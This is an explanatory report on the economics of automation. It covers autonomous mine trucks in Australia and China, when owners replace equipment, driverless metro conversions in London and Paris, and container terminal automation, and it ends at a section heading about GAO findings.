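Mines also build haul roads about 15% wider for autonomous trucks, Price and colleagues report, because on-board sensors can mistake a bank of earth at the roadside for an obstacle and stop the truck. A truck 8.3 metres wide needs a road of 32 to 34 metres instead of 29. In a deep pit, wider roads make the walls slope more gently, which usually means digging out more waste rock. Graders and bulldozers work longer hours to keep the surface smooth. Autonomous trucks also tend to follow exactly the same line. In *Automation Experience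 with a Global Perspective*, Haight and Burgess-Limerick's 2023 study of mines in several countries for the US government's occupational safety institute, a water-cart driver said the roads had become rougher since the trucks arrived. The driver suggested varying the trucks' paths to avoid "tram tracks", especially at intersections.

Price and colleagues, who are mining consultants, say driverless trucks usually take about a year to reach full performance, as staff learn to program routes and work around them. If the truck in the example saved nothing in its first year, the present value of its labour saving would fall by about $340,000.

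### How the trucks work

An autonomous haul truck follows a route that has already been mapped. Staff survey the roads, loading areas and dumps and keep the map up to date. The truck finds its position using high-precision GPS, supported by inertial sensors and wheel measurements, and uses radar, lidar and cameras to detect obstacles. An onboard computer operates the steering, throttle and brakes, usually through electronic controls that a modern truck already has.

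Dispatch software decides where each truck goes next. It might send an empty truck to an excavator with a shorter queue. The system gives the truck a "permission line", the stretch of road it may use. The truck drives to the excavator, positions itself under the bucket and waits for a human operator to load it, then carries the rock to a crusher or dump. If it loses its radio connection, it stops.

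Anyone who drives into the autonomous operating zone needs a vehicle that broadcasts its position, or an escort that does. The system sets a buffer around that vehicle and makes trucks slow down or stop before they reach it. A screen in the cab shows the driver the planned paths of nearby trucks. The Department of Mines and Petroleum also advises mines to consider separate roads for light vehicles. It requires a mine already operating to treat automation as a substantial change and update the safety plan it files with the regulator.

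All this depends on the control system's map matching the ground. One night in August 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia, a controller sent an autonomous truck through a right turn towards an excavator. The intersection was in the control system but not marked on the road, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know where the truck was heading and could not avoid it. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop before they collided.

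### From the first fleets to 2026

Manufacturers began testing autonomous trucks in open-pit mines in the early 1990s, but the first commercial fleets started work in 2008, in Chile and Australia. Komatsu supplied the first commercial system. Caterpillar followed in 2013 with fleets at two Western Australian mines, Jimblebar and Fortescue's Solomon. By early 2018 Rio Tinto's autonomous trucks had moved a billion tonnes at five Pilbara mines.

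Labour costs were one motive for adopting driverless trucks in Australia. *Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining* (Bellamy and Pravica, 2011) described how mining companies needed other savings to offset rising pay. The Pilbara is remote and very hot, and many of its workers fly in for their shifts, so employing a driver there costs more than the wage alone. Its iron-ore mines are also large and move the same kind of rock along the same kind of road for years. According to the Western Australian code of practice, automation may be less suitable for geologically complicated deposits.

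Australian coal mines turned to autonomous trucks later. The first commercial agreement came in 2018, when Whitehaven Coal arranged to run six Hitachi trucks at its Maules Creek mine. Wood Mackenzie blamed the delay on more complex mining conditions and high capital costs.

Komatsu's 1,000th autonomous ultra-class truck, commissioned in April 2026, carries 290 tonnes and works at the Barrick-operated Nevada Gold Mines, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). Komatsu took 18 years to reach that number, whereas Chinese mines added more autonomous trucks than that in the year to July 2025, though probably much smaller ones.

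### Hours, output and jobs

The most consistently reported gain is that trucks work more hours. Price and colleagues write that mines normally schedule a truck for 5,000 to 6,000 hours a year, and that autonomous trucks can reach 7,000 because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. A mine that goes from 6,000 to 7,000 hours per truck can use six trucks for work that used to take seven.

The operators' own figures vary. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its autonomous trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. In 2016 the advantage was 1,000 hours, according to Mining Magazine's *Rio provides AutoHaul update*. Leung and colleagues cite a report for an intergovernmental mining forum that put the fall in Rio Tinto's operating costs at 13%. Fortescue (2020) claimed a 30% increase in productivity.

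These figures all come directly or indirectly from the companies, and none comes from a controlled comparison. A mine that automates its trucks also builds better roads, which would help human drivers too. The true figure is probably closer to Rio Tinto's 15% than Fortescue's 30%, since Wood Mackenzie also estimated 15% to 20% for iron ore.

The value of the extra hours depends on the rest of the mine. If the processing plant is already full, faster haulage only adds to the pile of ore outside, although the mine may be able to buy fewer trucks next time. Vale is adding processing capacity as it automates its Salobo copper mine in Brazil. The mine has 19 driverless Komatsu trucks and aims to move about 7% more material in total, Pitts reports in the trade journal Skillings. Salobo's Caterpillar trucks still have drivers.

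Mixed fleets like Salobo's are becoming more common. The first mines to automate mostly kept autonomous trucks apart from trucks with drivers, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a newer operator with 82 trucks to convert and haul roads too complex to divide. Mixing lets a mine convert gradually, but the autonomous trucks still queue behind trucks that stop for shift changes, and the mine has to pay for two ways of working.

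The labour savings are harder to find in mines' payrolls than in the formula. Companies told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they had generally made nobody redundant, and overall staff numbers did not usually fall. Mines moved drivers into other jobs and hired more technicians. Companies have good reason to say this, but if it is true, a mine saves on labour only when it grows without hiring or when people leave.

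Wood Mackenzie calculated that if trucks and workers both became 15% more productive at a typical Australian surface coal mine producing 10 million tonnes a year, costs would fall by $2.69 a tonne, or about 10%. If the mine neither cut staff nor produced more coal, the saving would be only about $1 a tonne. Jobs seem likely to go eventually. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028, according to the magazine MINE.

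Remote supervision is a small part of the remaining cost. One controller interviewed in Australia looked after about 25 trucks. If 4.5 people fill each controller's post, that is 0.18 of a job per truck. The Chinese supplier CiDi has reported one supervisor for about 100 trucks at some sites, which would save only another 0.135 of a job per truck. At $100,000 per job, that is $13,500 a year, compared with $370,000 from removing the drivers.

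Having too few controllers can cause other problems. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe controllers who went up to six hours without a break, and mines that struggled to replace those who burned out. A tired controller can stop or misdirect a whole fleet, rather than the single truck a driver operates.

### Injuries

Rio Tinto reported no injuries attributed to its autonomous trucks between 2008 and the start of 2018, and Caterpillar reported that nearly 200 million km of driving had caused no injuries that made a worker miss work. Part of the reason is that nobody is in the cab to get hurt.

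Comparisons of accidents and near misses are less clear. Rio Tinto told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that it had 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its other sites. But most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, and the company's mines elsewhere may differ in other ways.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, found a much smaller difference at a single Western Australian mine. Over five financial years, trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. Both kinds of truck worked at the same mine, which strengthens the comparison. The study counts many minor incidents, so it does not contradict a large fall in serious ones.

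Automation also changes the kind of accident that happens. A driverless truck has no driver to fall asleep, but it can't detect that a road is wet, so somebody has to set the system to slow it down. Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents involving autonomous trucks between 2010 and May 2021. In ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. In 18, a vehicle with a driver entered an autonomous truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. One driver cut across an intersection less than ten metres in front of a truck, perhaps because he trusted it to stop.

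Reducing injuries has a financial value, which the investment test leaves out unless the owner adds it to G. That value could be large for a company that has to stop a mine after every death.

### Why China bought so many trucks

Wages alone don't explain why China overtook Australia in driverless trucks, because drivers cost less in China. A Chinese mine that employs 3.5 drivers per truck at an assumed $20,000 a year each, and keeps 0.8 of a job per truck after automation, would save $54,000 per truck a year. Over eight years, that saving has a present value of about $310,000, which would not cover Wood Mackenzie's figure of $500,000 for a retrofit, even with no shared costs. Wages also change too slowly to explain why China's driverless fleet almost quadrupled in one year.

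Chinese mines did not gain much output either. People's Daily (2026) reports that driverless trucks reached 107% of the output of trucks with drivers at one coal mine in Xinjiang, and 98% at another in Inner Mongolia. Australian companies could justify their spending by the extra hours, but for these Chinese mines the important change was probably that driverless trucks were no longer slower.

Cheaper trucks and cheaper energy make up some of the difference. EACON, the dominant Chinese supplier, has manufacturers build trucks to its specifications and installs its software in them, according to its application to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX, 2025). A mine that buys one of these trucks doesn't have to convert an old one. More than 98% of EACON's trucks are electric, People's Daily reports.

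Another supplier claims in its application, published by HKEX (2026), that its electric driverless trucks move material at a cost 33.5% below that of ordinary diesel trucks and 18.7% below that of driverless trucks with a range extender, an engine that recharges the battery. These figures imply that the range-extended trucks move material for about 18% less than diesel ones. Roughly half of the total saving must therefore come from switching to fully electric trucks, and some of the rest probably comes from burning less fuel. The figures come from a document meant to attract investors, but they suggest that some mines bought the trucks for cheaper energy and got automation as part of the purchase.

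Some mines also had trouble hiring drivers. Zhang and colleagues write that Bayan Obo's drivers were ageing, that young people did not want the job, and that drivers' fatigue and the trucks' large blind spots led to frequent accidents. EACON aims its trucks at places where labour is scarce. When a mine cannot fill a driver's job, the truck stands idle, which costs the mine much more than the driver's wage. But these shortages build up over years, so they cannot alone explain the sudden jump.

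State policy fits the timing better. Seven government bodies, including the emergency ministry and the mine safety regulator, set a target for robots to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. Open-pit coal mines have 87.7% of China's driverless mine trucks, according to People's Daily. State-owned China Energy had the world's largest autonomous mine truck fleet in July 2025, with 509 trucks. But the second-largest fleet, with 420 trucks, belonged to a private company, Guanghui Energy. Coal mines would also probably have the most driverless trucks even without the policy, because they move so much rock.

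The most likely explanation is that the policy arrived just as the trucks became good enough and cheap enough for mines to comply. Since all three changes happened within a few years, the fleet counts cannot show how much each contributed. Comparing coal mines under the target with similar quarries outside it would be more informative.

Australia's growth was slower, at about 10% in the same year, partly because it started early. By 2023 about 82% of the trucks at Rio Tinto's Western Australian iron-ore mines were autonomous, so much of the remaining market is mines that are smaller or harder to automate. China may reach the same point. People's Daily forecasts that China's fleet will approach 10,000 trucks within a few years, but also reports that small and medium-sized mines invest too little because the payback takes too long.

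## Replacement cycles: new metro lines, conversions and retrofit kits

Whether automation pays also depends on when the owner buys it. An owner whose trains or trucks still work has already paid for them, so automation has to cost less than continuing to run them, and it seldom does until they are nearly worn out.

### Why owners wait

Take a mine with a truck that runs well but needs drivers. The price the mine paid for the truck no longer matters, because neither keeping it nor scrapping it will bring that money back. What counts is the yearly cost of running it, which is mostly fuel, repairs and drivers. A new driverless truck needs fuel and repairs too, and the mine also has to buy it. To compare a price with a yearly cost, the mine can spread the price I over the new truck's life of L years, at a discount rate r, as an equal annual charge A:

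A = I × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

If a large truck costs $5 million and lasts 12 years (both are round assumptions), the annual charge at 8% is about $663,000. Removing the drivers saves about $370,000 a year at a mine that spends $100,000 on each job, as in the earlier example. A mine that scrapped a working truck only to remove its drivers would therefore lose about $293,000 a year.

Once the old truck wears out, the mine has to buy another one anyway, so it only has to decide whether the driverless version is worth the extra price. If automation adds $500,000, the extra annual charge is about $66,000, for the same saving of $370,000. Wages and technology are the same in both cases, so the answer changes only because of the old truck's age.

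Between those two dates, repairs cost more each year. The mine should replace the truck early once the old one costs $293,000 a year more to fuel and repair than a new one would. Labour savings therefore bring replacement forward, but they rarely justify scrapping a machine midway through its life.

Converting a metro line is harder because, according to UITP in International Railway Journal, new signalling has to be combined with new or heavily modified trains and platform-edge protection. UITP expects operators that convert when the old equipment reaches the end of its life to recover the investment within a decade.

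With no driver to see someone fall onto the track, unattended metro lines usually have platform screen doors, barriers along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped. At the end of 2018, 77% of stations on these lines had them, by UITP's count, and most of the others relied on sensors that detect someone on the track. Platform doors have to line up with the doors of every train that stops there, so a line with two kinds of train may have to replace one kind before installing them.

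Trains and signals also wear out at different times. Suppose a line opens with new trains that last 40 years and new signals that last 25. The signals need replacing in years 25 and 50, and the trains in year 40. An operator who wants to replace both at once must either scrap signals with ten years of life left or run the trains for ten years past their 40-year life.

### The turnover rule

Metro equipment does last about that long. When Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, invited bids for new trains in 2016, it assumed 40-year contracts, according to clondoner92's *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube* (2026), a blog post that reproduces TfL's answers to freedom of information requests. The Central line's trains date from 1992. TfL is fitting them with new motors and electrical systems and expects to finish at the end of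 2029, when the trains will be 37 years old and still have years of service left.

Control systems age faster than trains. Line 14 in Paris opened in 1998 as an unattended line, and its operator had replaced the original control system by 2024, according to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026). The work took about a thousand night-time jobs a year while trains kept running by day. The owner of an automated line must therefore renew a large, expensive system before the trains wear out. RATP Dev's *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique*, the French edition of the operator's 2026 study, ranks obsolete technology among the industry's main risks for this reason.

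Equipment lives limit how fast automation can spread. If equipment lasts L years and owners replace it evenly, they replace a fraction t/L of it in t years. Only some of those buyers will choose automation. If their share is p, then:

Automated share after t years = p × t ÷ L

For example, a city with 400 trains that each last 40 years replaces ten a year. If half of the new trains could run without staff, 50 of the 400, or 12.5%, could do so after ten years. It would take 40 years to reach half the fleet, and the share would then stay there unless the city bought a higher proportion of trains that could run without staff.

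The table applies the rule to four kinds of equipment, assuming half of all buyers choose automation. The service lives for trains and signals are close to those in the London and Paris examples. The lives for cranes and trucks are assumptions, and a truck's life depends heavily on how many hours a year it works.

| Equipment | Life | Replaced in 10 years | Automated after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
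| Metro trains | 40 years | 25% | 12.5% |
| Metro signals | 25 years | 40% | 20% |
| Quay cranes | 25 years | 40% | 20% |
| Mine trucks | 12 years | 83% | 42% |

Mining trucks are replaced more than three times as often as trains, which helps explain why mines could change their fleets within a decade while old metros hardly changed.

The rule gives a ceiling for ordinary replacement in a sector that is not growing. New lines, new mines and kits that automate existing machines let automation spread faster, while refurbishment slows it down. If a city extends the life of its trains from 40 years to 50, it replaces 20% of them in ten years instead of 25%.

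Replacement is also less evenly spread over time than the rule assumes, because a metro usually orders trains for a whole line at once. An operator that misses the chance to automate with one order may wait decades for the next.

### London plans a conversion and drops it

London tried to plan for its trains and signals wearing out at the same time. In about 2010, TfL proposed new trains and signals of a common design for four of its deep lines, the Piccadilly, Central, Bakerloo and Waterloo & City. It hoped to run all of them without drivers except the Bakerloo, which shares track with other trains in the north. A 2014 plan for the city's infrastructure included unattended trains and platform doors on the Central and Piccadilly lines.

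From 2015 the government cut its grants to TfL, and the plan failed. In 2018 TfL ordered 94 Piccadilly line trains from Siemens, with options for the other lines, but it put off the new signalling, which still had no funding in May 2026. On TfL's latest schedule, the new trains will enter service between December 2026 and June 2027, with drivers and the old signals. They can be converted to driverless running later, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*, but TfL has missed the chance to pay for trains, signals and doors as a single project.

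The best evidence on what a conversion would cost comes from a TfL business case dated August 2020. TfL had lost most of its fare income in the pandemic, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wanted to make driverless trains a condition of further government support. TfL prepared the analysis for a government-ordered review of its finances by KPMG. Aslef, the train drivers' union, which opposed driverless trains, received a leaked copy that October, but the figures are TfL's own.

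TfL estimated that converting the whole network to GoA4 would cost more than £7 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. Savings and extra revenue would offset only about £1.4 billion of that, a fifth, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. TfL put the saving in operating costs at 5% "relative to upfront costs". If that means 5% of £7 billion, running costs would fall by about £350 million over the life of the equipment, and most of the £1.4 billion would come from extra fares.

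The operating saving was small because TfL did not expect to remove the staff. London's deep lines run in narrow single-track tunnels without walkways, and some stations are far apart. *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, Hawkins's summary of the leaked case, explains that TfL therefore expected to keep an attendant on each train, with fewer qualifications than a driver, which would cancel most of the savings. Drivers earned at least £55,000 a year at the time, according to FulhamSW6's *Leaked Report Says Driverless Tube Trains Unviable*. If an attendant earned £40,000, TfL would save only about a quarter of the pay for each cab and would still have to maintain the platform doors.

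TfL's analysts also compared conversion dates and found a much weaker case for converting existing trains and infrastructure in the middle of their lives, because of higher costs, more risk and the shorter time left to collect the benefits. At a discount rate of 3.5%, which the UK Treasury used for public projects at the time, a saving of £1 a year is worth about £11.50 today if it lasts 15 years and £21.40 if it lasts 40. An operator that converts a line when its trains have 15 years left therefore gets little more than half the benefit it would get over 40 years, and may have to pay again when the new trains arrive.

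Accounts differ a little on the value of introducing driverless trains during an upgrade. Transport Network quotes the business case as finding "reasonable value for money" in driverless trains when they come with a full upgrade of the line and its trains. BBC News' *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study* applies that phrase only to automatic trains on which a driver or attendant still controls the doors, and reports that full automation was poor value. Hawkins's summary falls between the two: adding driverless operation during an upgrade brings some benefit, but most of the gain comes from ordinary automatic driving at GoA2. None of the accounts supports the idea that conversion would pay for itself, and TfL did not expect it to do so over the life of the equipment, even on the best lines.

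A public project can be reasonable value and still lose money, because analysts also count benefits that bring the operator no cash. In London these would include fewer people falling on the track and easier boarding for wheelchair users. But TfL could keep its drivers and still get most of these benefits by installing platform doors and gap fillers, which bridge the space between train and platform.

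Platform doors would be awkward to install on much of the London Underground. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* gives the example of Turnham Green, where the District and Piccadilly lines could use the same platforms but have trains of different designs, so platform doors that fitted one would block the other. At Bank, the platforms curve so sharply that straight carriages overlap the platform edge as they pass, leaving little room for doors. Britain requires platform doors on new unattended lines. The Docklands Light Railway, which has an attendant aboard its trains, runs without them because it opened in the 1980s under older rules.

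TfL also expected full automation to slow trains in places, because gap fillers would have to extend and retract at each stop and staff would have to change over wherever a train left the automated part of a line. But it expected services to recover faster after disruption.

The Waterloo & City line, with two stations, four platforms and five trains, had one of the stronger cases for conversion. The lines just below the surface had the weakest. The Victoria line's case was better than the Piccadilly's because it has a small fleet and few platforms, all busy. These differences make sense if the cost of conversion depends mostly on the number of platforms and trains, while the benefits depend on the number of passengers.

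The government kept pursuing the idea, and in June 2021 it made further funding conditional on TfL preparing business cases for GoA3 on the Waterloo & City and Piccadilly lines. A feasibility assessment dated April 2023, which seems to come from this work, found no insurmountable technical or operational obstacle to GoA4, according to clondoner92, but found that a conversion would take about a decade and would have to coincide with new trains and signals. TfL would keep a member of staff on every train for the foreseeable future. The assessment estimated that a gradual upgrade would have very high long-term economic value but would lose TfL money. TfL later released the document with parts withheld.

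On November 21, 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, confirmed that the work would go no further, according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. The study, led by the Department for Transport, had concluded that conversion would cost billions of pounds per line and would be most practical alongside new trains, signals and platform doors. That conclusion supports the leaked case on timing, but Khan's answer, quoted in CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved*, gives no breakdown of the cost, so the study doesn't provide an independent check of the £7 billion. By May 2026 TfL had no plans for driverless trains on any Underground line.

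### Paris converts two old lines

Paris has fully automated two existing metro lines, a kind of conversion that London gave up on. Line 1, the oldest and busiest in the city, became fully automatic in 2012, and Line 4, the second busiest, followed on December 17, 2023. The operator, RATP, kept both lines open during the work without a major interruption.

For Line 1, RATP carried out 13,500 jobs, mostly at night. It raised platforms first, then installed platform doors, then replaced the signalling, and brought in driverless trains a few at a time. By February 2012, the platforms, doors and signals were finished, but only 24 of the 49 new trains had arrived, according to the regional transport authority (Île-de-France Mobilités, 2012). Meanwhile, RATP was moving Line 1's 52 older trains to Line 4.

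For several months, driverless trains shared the line with trains that had drivers. This let RATP convert gradually, but the line had both the frequent short delays caused by ordinary trains and the rare long delays caused by automatic ones, according to another presentation from Île-de-France Mobilités (2012). The agency expected the full benefit only after the last driver had left. Drivers moved to other lines under a reported agreement with their union, according to a post on District Dave's Forum.

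Converting Paris Metro Line 4 to driverless operation took about eight years. Siemens won the signalling contract in 2015, works began in 2016, and a new control centre took over in 2020. RATP tested empty driverless trains from June 2022, put four into service that September, and made evening and weekend service fully automatic in May 2023. Île-de-France Mobilités paid the full cost of about €480 million, according to RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024). The project included more than five kilometres of platform doors at 29 stations. The installers had learned from Line 1, and each of the 1,062 doors worked the morning after it was installed.

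Paris also automated Line 4 without buying a whole new fleet. Only 20 of the line's 52 trains were new, according to Railway Gazette. The other 32 came from Line 14, which was already automatic. A city with several similar lines can move trains between them, so it can convert one line without scrapping its fleet. The mixed fleet on Line 4 meant that the signalling had to control three types of train, which was one of the project's biggest difficulties.

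Converting Line 4 cost about €9.2 million per train, roughly three times what removing the driver of a metro train was worth in the earlier example, so labour savings alone would not repay it. Stéphane Maillet of Île-de-France Mobilités told RATP Dev that the choice to automate depends above all on how complex a line is to run and how much capacity it needs. RATP says the conversion raised the regularity of service from 79% to 98% and cut energy use by 15%. Automation also lets controllers add trains at short notice when a crowd gathers, without finding drivers.

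Line 1 reportedly had a payback period of 15 years, longer than the decade UITP suggests, though the figure comes from the leaked London case rather than an audited French account. If the benefits last 40 years, a 15-year payback gives a return of about 6% a year. That is good for a public authority that discounts at 3.5%, but a mining company that wants 8% would turn it down.

The stations and tunnels in Paris were easier to convert than London's. Line 1 runs in shallow tunnels with two tracks side by side, its stations are close together, and most of its platforms are straight. According to Verdict, its platforms were also at nearly the same level, while London's vary in height and in distance from the train. A deputy mayor of London told the city's assembly in 2022 that adding evacuation walkways would mean widening whole tunnels.

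TfL sent a team to Paris to ask how it was done. The French operators said they could not have justified the kind of retrofit the British government was proposing, according to TfL's commissioner, Andy Byford, quoted in Barnet Post's *TfL rejects driverless trains* (2022). This is useful evidence because the French had reason to be proud of their own project, yet they agreed with TfL about mid-life conversion.

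The next Paris conversions follow the same pattern. The regional authority voted in 2022 to automate Line 13, which will get new trains from 2027 and should be fully automatic by 2035. It is also considering Lines 7 and 8, partly because they are getting the same new trains.

Few other cities have followed. In 2019 UITP listed seven European cities with confirmed plans to convert about 11 lines in all. It also counted more than 140 metro lines, opened in the 1970s and 1980s, whose owners would soon have to replace critical equipment. The two lists don't match exactly, since some of the lines to be converted are much older, but they suggest that fewer than one owner in ten was automating when replacing equipment, and so that p in the turnover rule was below 0.1. UITP expected conversions to provide less than 7% of the new automated length by 2028.

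### Most new lines opened with drivers

If replacement cycles were the main obstacle to automation, nearly all new metro lines would run unattended, because a new line has no old trains to scrap or old signals to match, and its designers can build the platforms straight and level. So many of the world's metros are new that most would be automatic by now.

We can check this against UITP's figures. The table shows how much length the world's metros added, in total and at GoA4. The third row covers the periods of the first two rows combined.

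| Period | All metro length added | GoA4 length added | GoA4 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 to end of 2020 | 7,780 km | 780 km | 10% |
| End of 2020 to end of 2023 | 3,161 km | 1,002 km | 32% |
| End of 2010 to end of 2023 | 10,941 km | 1,782 km | 16% |

A few of the automated kilometres were conversions such as Paris Line 4, so the share for new track is slightly lower still.

If cities had left every old line alone after 2010 but made every new kilometre unattended, 56% of the world's metro length would have been automatic by the end of 2023. The actual figure was 11%. Replacement cycles can explain why old lines kept their drivers, but they can't explain this gap, because about half of the metro length that still had drivers in 2023 had opened since 2010.

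For some of that new track, cities had little choice about automation. A city that extends a staffed line by three stations will run the same staffed trains to the end of it. Between 2020 and 2023 the number of lines worldwide grew by 12%, or about 89 lines, while their total length grew by 18%, or 3,161 km. If the new lines were of average length, 24.6 km, they made up about 2,200 km of that growth, and extensions made up the rest. Even if all the new automated track was on new lines, the automated share of those lines would be at most about 46%. By this estimate, more than half of new lines still have drivers, so extensions explain only part of the recent shortfall.

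China explains much more, since it built over two-thirds of the length added between 2010 and 2023. The Barcelona operator TMB, citing UITP figures, reported that only 12% of the world's new metro length in 2015 to 2017 was at GoA4, compared with 32% outside China. These percentages imply that China opened about 1,400 km in those three years, almost all of it with drivers.

The most likely reason is that Chinese manufacturers did not yet sell unattended systems. In 2018 five Chinese companies supplied the radio-based signalling that modern metros use, but their standard products were for GoA2. The first unattended line built with Chinese technology, the Yanfang line in Beijing, opened in December 2017. Foreign companies had sold unattended systems for years, and Chinese cities could have bought them, but few did.

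Government policy helped the domestic suppliers catch up. China made radio-based signalling compulsory for metros, reserved radio bandwidth for it, and paid a group of universities to write common specifications so that one company's equipment would work with another's. That reduced a city's risk of depending on a single supplier. After the Yanfang line opened, cities planned another 37 unattended lines for the following five years.

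Low wages probably mattered too. If staff costs are $20,000 a year instead of $100,000, the labour saving on a metro train in the earlier example falls from $3.4 million to about $680,000 over 30 years. But wages did not jump in 2017, when the supply of Chinese systems changed. A line also takes years to design and build, so cities were still opening staffed lines in 2019 and 2020 that they had specified before the Yanfang line existed. The GoA4 share of new length then rose from a tenth in the 2010s to almost a third.

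UITP had expected a faster change. In 2019 it forecast that the GoA4 share of new lines would rise from 10% to 48% by 2022. It later put the GoA4 share of length added during 2022 at 28%. Some of the difference could be because the later figure includes extensions as well as new lines.

About two-thirds of the new metro length outside China in 2015 to 2017 was not at GoA4, and Chinese suppliers cannot be the reason. Possible reasons include cost, the bargaining power of staff and regulators' demands.

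Replacement cycles matter more once a city has made its choice. A staffed line that opened in 2015 with 40-year trains won't need new trains until 2055, though its signals may need replacing around 2040. Cities' decisions in the 2010s will therefore hold down the automated share for decades, even if every new line from now on runs unattended.

### Retrofit kits for mine trucks

Mines can avoid most of this delay. A retrofit kit adds sensors, a computer and electronic controls to a truck the mine already owns, so the mine can automate without buying a new one.

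The kit then has to pay for itself only over the truck's remaining life. At the wages and conversion cost in the earlier example, a mine recovers the cost of converting any truck with more than about 18 months left. If trucks last 12 years and their ages are evenly spread, seven-eighths of the fleet would be worth converting immediately. The mine could automate only a twelfth of the fleet each year through ordinary replacement. These figures exclude costs shared across the mine, and they would not hold at Chinese wages.

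At the Havana Pit, a gold mine in Western Australia, the Chinese supplier EACON has fitted its system to six Komatsu HD1500 trucks that were already working there. Krishnan reports in Skillings that the trucks now haul without drivers on day and night shifts. Night work is a harder test because the trucks must share the site with staffed machines in poorer visibility.

Kits also help with fleets of mixed makes. At Salobo, the Brazilian mine where only the Komatsu trucks are driverless, Vale could install a second system from Caterpillar for the rest, or use a kit from a supplier that works with several makes. A second system would require another control room process and more training. A kit would have to exchange data with the mine's existing dispatch software, and mechanics would have to be able to maintain the converted trucks.

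Mines can convert trucks one at a time because each truck is largely independent of the others. A mine can convert six, keep the rest as they are, and stop if the results disappoint. A metro operator can also fit new controls to old trains, as Paris did when it adapted its trains to run on more than one line, but it benefits only when the signals, the platform doors and the whole fleet are ready.

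But retrofitting is not yet the main way mines automate. Six trucks at one pit is a small trial compared with the thousands of trucks that Chinese mines have bought in the past two years, many of them new with the system already installed. Kits should matter most at mines with well-paid drivers and mid-life trucks, especially smaller mines that cannot afford to replace a whole fleet at once.

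## Container ports: when automated equipment works but does not always pay

Container terminals are harder to automate one machine at a time than mines, because each container passes through several machines in turn and a delay at one holds up the rest. The equipment has worked since 1993, when the first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam. Automated terminals usually need fewer workers per container, but many have been slower than their owners expected, and some owners will wait 15 years or more to recover their investment.

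### From ship to truck

A container of shoes is due to arrive by ship and leave by truck. Before the ship docks, the terminal operating system, the software that tracks containers and assigns jobs to the machines, reserves a place for the container in the yard. Dockworkers board the ship and undo the rods that hold the stacks together. People still do this job at automated terminals, according to *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023), a study based on a survey of the companies that run them.

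A ship-to-shore crane on the quay lowers a steel frame onto the container, locks it to the four top corners and lifts. The operator usually sits in a cabin high on the crane, but at some terminals works from an office using cameras.

The crane sets the container down on the quay or on a vehicle, which at an ordinary terminal is often a truck with a driver. Some automated terminals use guided vehicles, flat driverless carriers that have to be under the crane when the container comes down. Others use automated straddle carriers, which pick containers up from the ground, so the crane can put one down and go back for the next without waiting.

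In the yard, an automated gantry crane, which spans a block of stacked containers, lifts the container of shoes into place, and a person at a desk helps if needed. At Long Beach Container Terminal in California, four people can control all 48 yard cranes at once, LAist reports, while a traditional terminal has an operator in a booth on top of each crane.

A few days later a truck comes to collect the shoes. Cameras and radio tags at the gate identify the truck and the container. The yard crane then digs out the container and lowers it onto the truck.

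Exceptions can occur at every step. If a container has been twisted in a storm, the locks may not fit its corners, and a crew has to lift it another way. Open-top containers and containers of unusual weight also need manual handling, which interrupts normal work in the automated area. Some of the people GAO interviewed pointed out that fog or heavy rain can blind the cameras and sensors when an operator in the cabin could still see.

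Late trucks can also create extra work in the yard. The software is meant to stack containers so that the next one to leave is on top, but if a truck comes a day late, other containers may be on top of the one it needs. Taking a random container from a stack five high means moving two others on average, compared with one in a stack three high. Automated yards stack containers densely to save land, so they depend more on knowing when trucks will come. They can fix some of the disorder by re-sorting the stacks at night.

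### Why a faster crane may not speed up the terminal

A terminal unloads a ship only as fast as its slowest step. For one quay crane:

Containers per hour = the smallest of Q, V × 60 ÷ t, and Y

Q is the number of containers the crane can lift per hour, V is the number of vehicles serving it, t is each vehicle's round-trip time in minutes, and Y is the number of containers the yard can accept from that crane per hour.

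Suppose a crane can make 27 lifts an hour and is served by four vehicles, each carrying one container per 12-minute trip. The vehicles can carry only 20 containers an hour, so the crane is idle for about a quarter of the time. A new crane that could make 35 lifts an hour would still unload only 20 containers. Two more vehicles would raise the rate to 27 an hour if the yard can keep up and the extra vehicles don't delay one another.

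TraPac, a terminal in Los Angeles, opened its automated section in 2016. Knatz and colleagues report that TraPac planned for 27 crane moves an hour but at first achieved only 20, because it had too few of the carriers that take containers from the quay to the yard.

The crane can also be the slow step. One terminal manager told Knatz and colleagues that remotely controlled quay cranes take 20 to 30% longer per container than cranes with an operator aboard. In McKinsey's article *The future of automated ports*, an executive of a global port operator reported a larger gap, with fully automated terminals averaging in the low 20s of moves an hour and many conventional ones in the high 30s. If five cranes had to move 4,000 containers for a ship, the work would take about 36 hours at 22 moves an hour per crane and about 22 hours at 37, a difference of more than half a day at each call.

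A terminal saves on wages when it moves more containers per worker, but a shipping line mostly cares how soon its ship can leave. Marc Levinson writes in *Automation on the Docks* that automation seems to have raised the number of containers moved per worker hour at most terminals, but in many cases has not shortened ships' time in port.

### What GAO found

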